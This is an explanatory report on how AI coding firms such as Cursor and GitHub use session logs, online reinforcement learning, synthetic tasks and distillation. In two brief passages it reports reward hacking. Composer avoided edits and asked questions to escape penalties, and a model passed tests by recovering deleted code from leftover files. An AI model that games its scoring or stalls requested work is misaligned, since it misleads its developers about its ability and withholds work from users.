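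Copilot had the most users for years, but GitHub seems to have made little use of their records to train its models, so Copilot's decline doesn't necessarily show that usage data is worth little. GitHub says it built its initial models from public data and hand-written examples. It started training on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot only in the past year, and says this led users to accept more suggestions in several programming languages. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it began training on individual customers' interactions on April 24, 2026, unless they opted out.

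### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor started using such records earlier. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

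In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average score for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training on these scores teaches the model to stay silent when the chance is below 25%. The process has four steps:

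1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model.
2. It records which suggestions they accept.
3. Its software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average score.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted version and starts again. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. They would see about 21 fewer unwanted suggestions.

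This method needs users' responses to the model's own latest suggestions, so a competitor would need many current users and would gain little from an archive of last year's responses. Cursor's Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours. An entrant with 1% of Cursor's traffic would need more than eight days to handle as many. It could train on smaller batches, but the results would be less reliable.

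### Logs of whole sessions

Coding agents produce longer records. For example, a developer asks an agent why customers keep getting logged out. The agent reads some files, runs a test, changes the code and reports that it has fixed the fault. The developer replies that the fault is still there, the agent tries again, and the developer keeps the second change. The log contains the request, each step the agent took and the failed attempt, as well as the solution, which is usually the only part that public code includes.

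A company can train a model to imitate the successful parts of such logs, or use the developers' reactions as scores. Cursor did the latter with its coding model, Composer. It collected billions of tokens of interactions, turned users' responses into scores, adjusted the model, tested it and released a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report the results of a live comparison for Composer 1.5:

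| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest gains in quality. If the figures are relative changes and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 18 more in every thousand would stay afterwards. Cursor didn't publish the starting levels or the uncertainty in its figures. Cursor can repeat the process, so the total gain may be larger, although later rounds will probably add less.

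Training on users' reactions can also reward the wrong behavior. At one stage, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. A new company could collect the same kind of logs and still get a worse model if it didn't notice such problems.

Firms can also use logs to learn what programmers ask for. Cursor's private test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public tests. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests. Real requests are thus shorter and vaguer but require more work. Cursor didn't need customer data to learn this, so an entrant with a few dozen engineers could build a similar test,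 though the test might not cover what other kinds of programmers need.

### Practice tasks with automatic checks

Developers can also create practice tasks that need no users. One way is to remove a feature from a working program:

1. A developer takes an open-source program that comes with many automatic tests.
2. Software deletes one feature, such as the ability to export a file, and confirms that the related tests now fail.
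3. The model makes several attempts to rebuild the feature.
4. The tests check each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely.

The program's existing tests check the answers, so nobody has to mark them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. But good tasks are harder to produce than they seem. In some, the model recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. It passed the tests without practising how to write the code, so someone had to find and close the loophole.

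An entrant can make these tasks from free code, but it has to pay for the computing power to run them many times. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A test can show that the export feature works, but it can't easily show whether the developer would have preferred a smaller change or wanted the agent to ask first. Usage records may give established firms their most lasting data advantage on such questions of judgement.

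### How Cursor built Composer

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on practice tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools the finished model would have.

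The extra code seems to have helped. In an experiment with a smaller open-weight model, the researchers compared three amounts of extra pre-training, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pre-training also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Cursor describes that score as comparable to those of the leading systems of the time. Cursor built the model's successor, Composer 2.5, the same way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

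Cursor, which began by reselling other developers' models, built a competitive one without paying for the first stage of training. We can't tell how much Cursor's customers contributed, because the researchers didn't train a matching model without what they had learned from usage. Cursor also depended on Moonshot's willingness to release its weights.

Cursor then used its logs to help train Grok 4.5, a model released in July 2026 by SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the model as aimed more at coding and agents' work than at chat. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5* says the training included "trillions of tokens" of interactions between developers and agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, for $60 billion according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

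The price covers Cursor's product, revenue and staff as well as its data, so we can't infer from it what the logs were worth. But Cursor (2026) described the benefit of the sale mainly as access to SpaceX's GPUs, which would let it build stronger and cheaper models. Even with records of millions of people's sessions, the company apparently needed more computing power. Its share had also fallen by a third in about six months, so the records hadn't kept developers from leaving.

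### Open alternatives to private logs

Trace Commons asks developers to donate logs of their sessions with coding agents and publishes them under a licence that allows any use with credit. AI-Radar's *The Trace Commons Initiative for a More Open AI Ecosystem* describes the project as a response to the records that Anthropic and OpenAI can gather through Claude Code and Codex. The article doesn't give a figure for how much Trace Commons has collected.

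Donated logs will be hard to collect on Cursor's scale. If an average session had 100,000 tokens, the project would need 10 million sessions to collect a trillion tokens. Many developers can't donate their sessions because the logs contain their employers' code. Even a willing donor may not be able to grant all the rights needed, since a log includes the assistant's answers, and the assistant's owner may forbid people to train competing models on them.

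Synthetic examples are easier to share. NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training dataset, released in 2025, has about 25 million examples, most of them science questions. About 2.2 million involve code or the use of software tools. At an assumed average of 10,000 tokens each, these would total 22 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of Cursor's contribution to Grok 4.5 if that was 2 trillion tokens. Token counts are only a rough guide to value, because session logs are repetitive, often including the same file many times, while NVIDIA's examples are shorter and cleaner. But open-weight models wrote NVIDIA's answers, so the dataset has no record of how developers responded when an answer disappointed them.

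The gap is smaller for practice tasks. In 2025, academics released SWE-smith, a set of about 50,000 tasks they made by adding faults to working open-source programs. They also released the software for making more, so an entrant can create as many as it can afford to run and check.

### Training on a rival's outputs

An entrant without usage records might instead distil a stronger model whose owner has them, training its own model on the stronger model's answers. For programming, the entrant can request ten solutions to each problem, run the tests and keep only the solutions that pass, which removes many of the stronger model's mistakes. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

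Training on a rival's outputs can transfer ways of solving problems, using tools and explaining results. If Anthropic had learned from its users that programmers prefer small changes, Claude's answers would tend to contain small changes, and a competitor that trained on those answers could learn the habit without seeing any user's records. The competitor would not get Claude's parameters or the original data, and it would learn only about the subjects it had asked about. It would also have to repeat some of the work whenever a better model came out.

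In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more detailed allegations against three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Some of the skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
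| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |

Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. As a rough calculation, if 16 million exchanges each produced 2,000 tokens at $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $640,000. Long coding sessions would cost more, and the competitor would still have to train its model. But even $6.4 million would be far less than the cost of attracting millions of programmers and recording their work.

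Anthropic's figures don't show how much the three companies' models improved. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 300 million tokens, although a small set of well-chosen examples can be valuable in post-training. In September 2026 several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on the practice.

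China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate when, for example, a company makes a smaller version of its own model. The two sides disagree about training on a competitor's model without permission.

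The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. These terms matter because US copyright generally doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine. They are hard to enforce against a company that hides its identity, and they may not bind someone who finds the outputs in a public dataset. Critics see a double standard, because the same companies trained on other people's writing without asking.

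Entrants that follow the terms have fewer models to learn from. They can distil open-weight models whose licences allow it, such as DeepSeek's R1, but these are usually less capable than the best closed models. Enforcement can also inconvenience these entrants. Anthropic now checks start-ups' accounts more strictly and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation.

If distillation works well, it weakens an incumbent's data advantage but also reduces the incumbent's reward for creating a better model. A company may be unwilling to spend $1 billion on an improvement that a competitor can partly copy for $10 million. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could also make US limits on chip sales to China less effective, since it can replace some of the computing needed to develop a skill independently.

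When a company trains on a rival's outputs, other companies can benefit too. Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. If Moonshot had used Claude's answers to train that model, Anthropic would have indirectly helped another competitor in coding tools, even though Cursor took no part in the copying. Anthropic's announcement doesn't establish whether this happened.

### Business customers and their own know-how

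Companies that use AI worry about losing their knowledge in a similar way. A bank's sessions with an assistant might reveal how the bank judges risky loans. The assistant's owner could use those sessions to build a product for other banks or to compete with the bank itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that many customers want stronger guarantees. Some ask for zero data retention, where the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and an adviser to business customers described their response as an "almost allergic reaction". OpenAI took the opportunity in August to stress that it still offered zero retention.

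Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July that companies using these models give up knowledge as well as money. He also predicted that customers would increasingly choose suppliers that can prove they don't exploit that knowledge (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Nadella has an interest in this argument because Microsoft sells a service that lets customers switch between models. GitHub's new Copilot policy applies to individual subscribers unless they opt out, but exempts business plans.

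A company that promises not to train on a customer's data can still learn from it in other ways. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) says OpenAI's contract lets it use anonymised, combined data to improve its services. He points to OpenAI's study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title. OpenAI could use such a study to learn which products businesses would pay for, even if it never trained a model on the messages. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software, and he doesn't show that OpenAI has used the study to compete with its customers.

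These restrictions weaken the data feedback loop. Suppose a coding assistant has a million users, of whom 700,000 are on business plans that forbid training, and half of the rest opt out. Only 150,000 users then supply training data. An entrant with 150,000 individual users who all agreed to share their data could collect about as many records with less than a sixth of the incumbent's users.

Businesses can also keep the logs and use them to train an open-weight model on computers they control. Forlini reports growing interest in running such models, but says they require more expertise and may be less capable at coding or financial analysis. A company that owned its logs could also give them to a new supplier, which would then start with records of how the company works.
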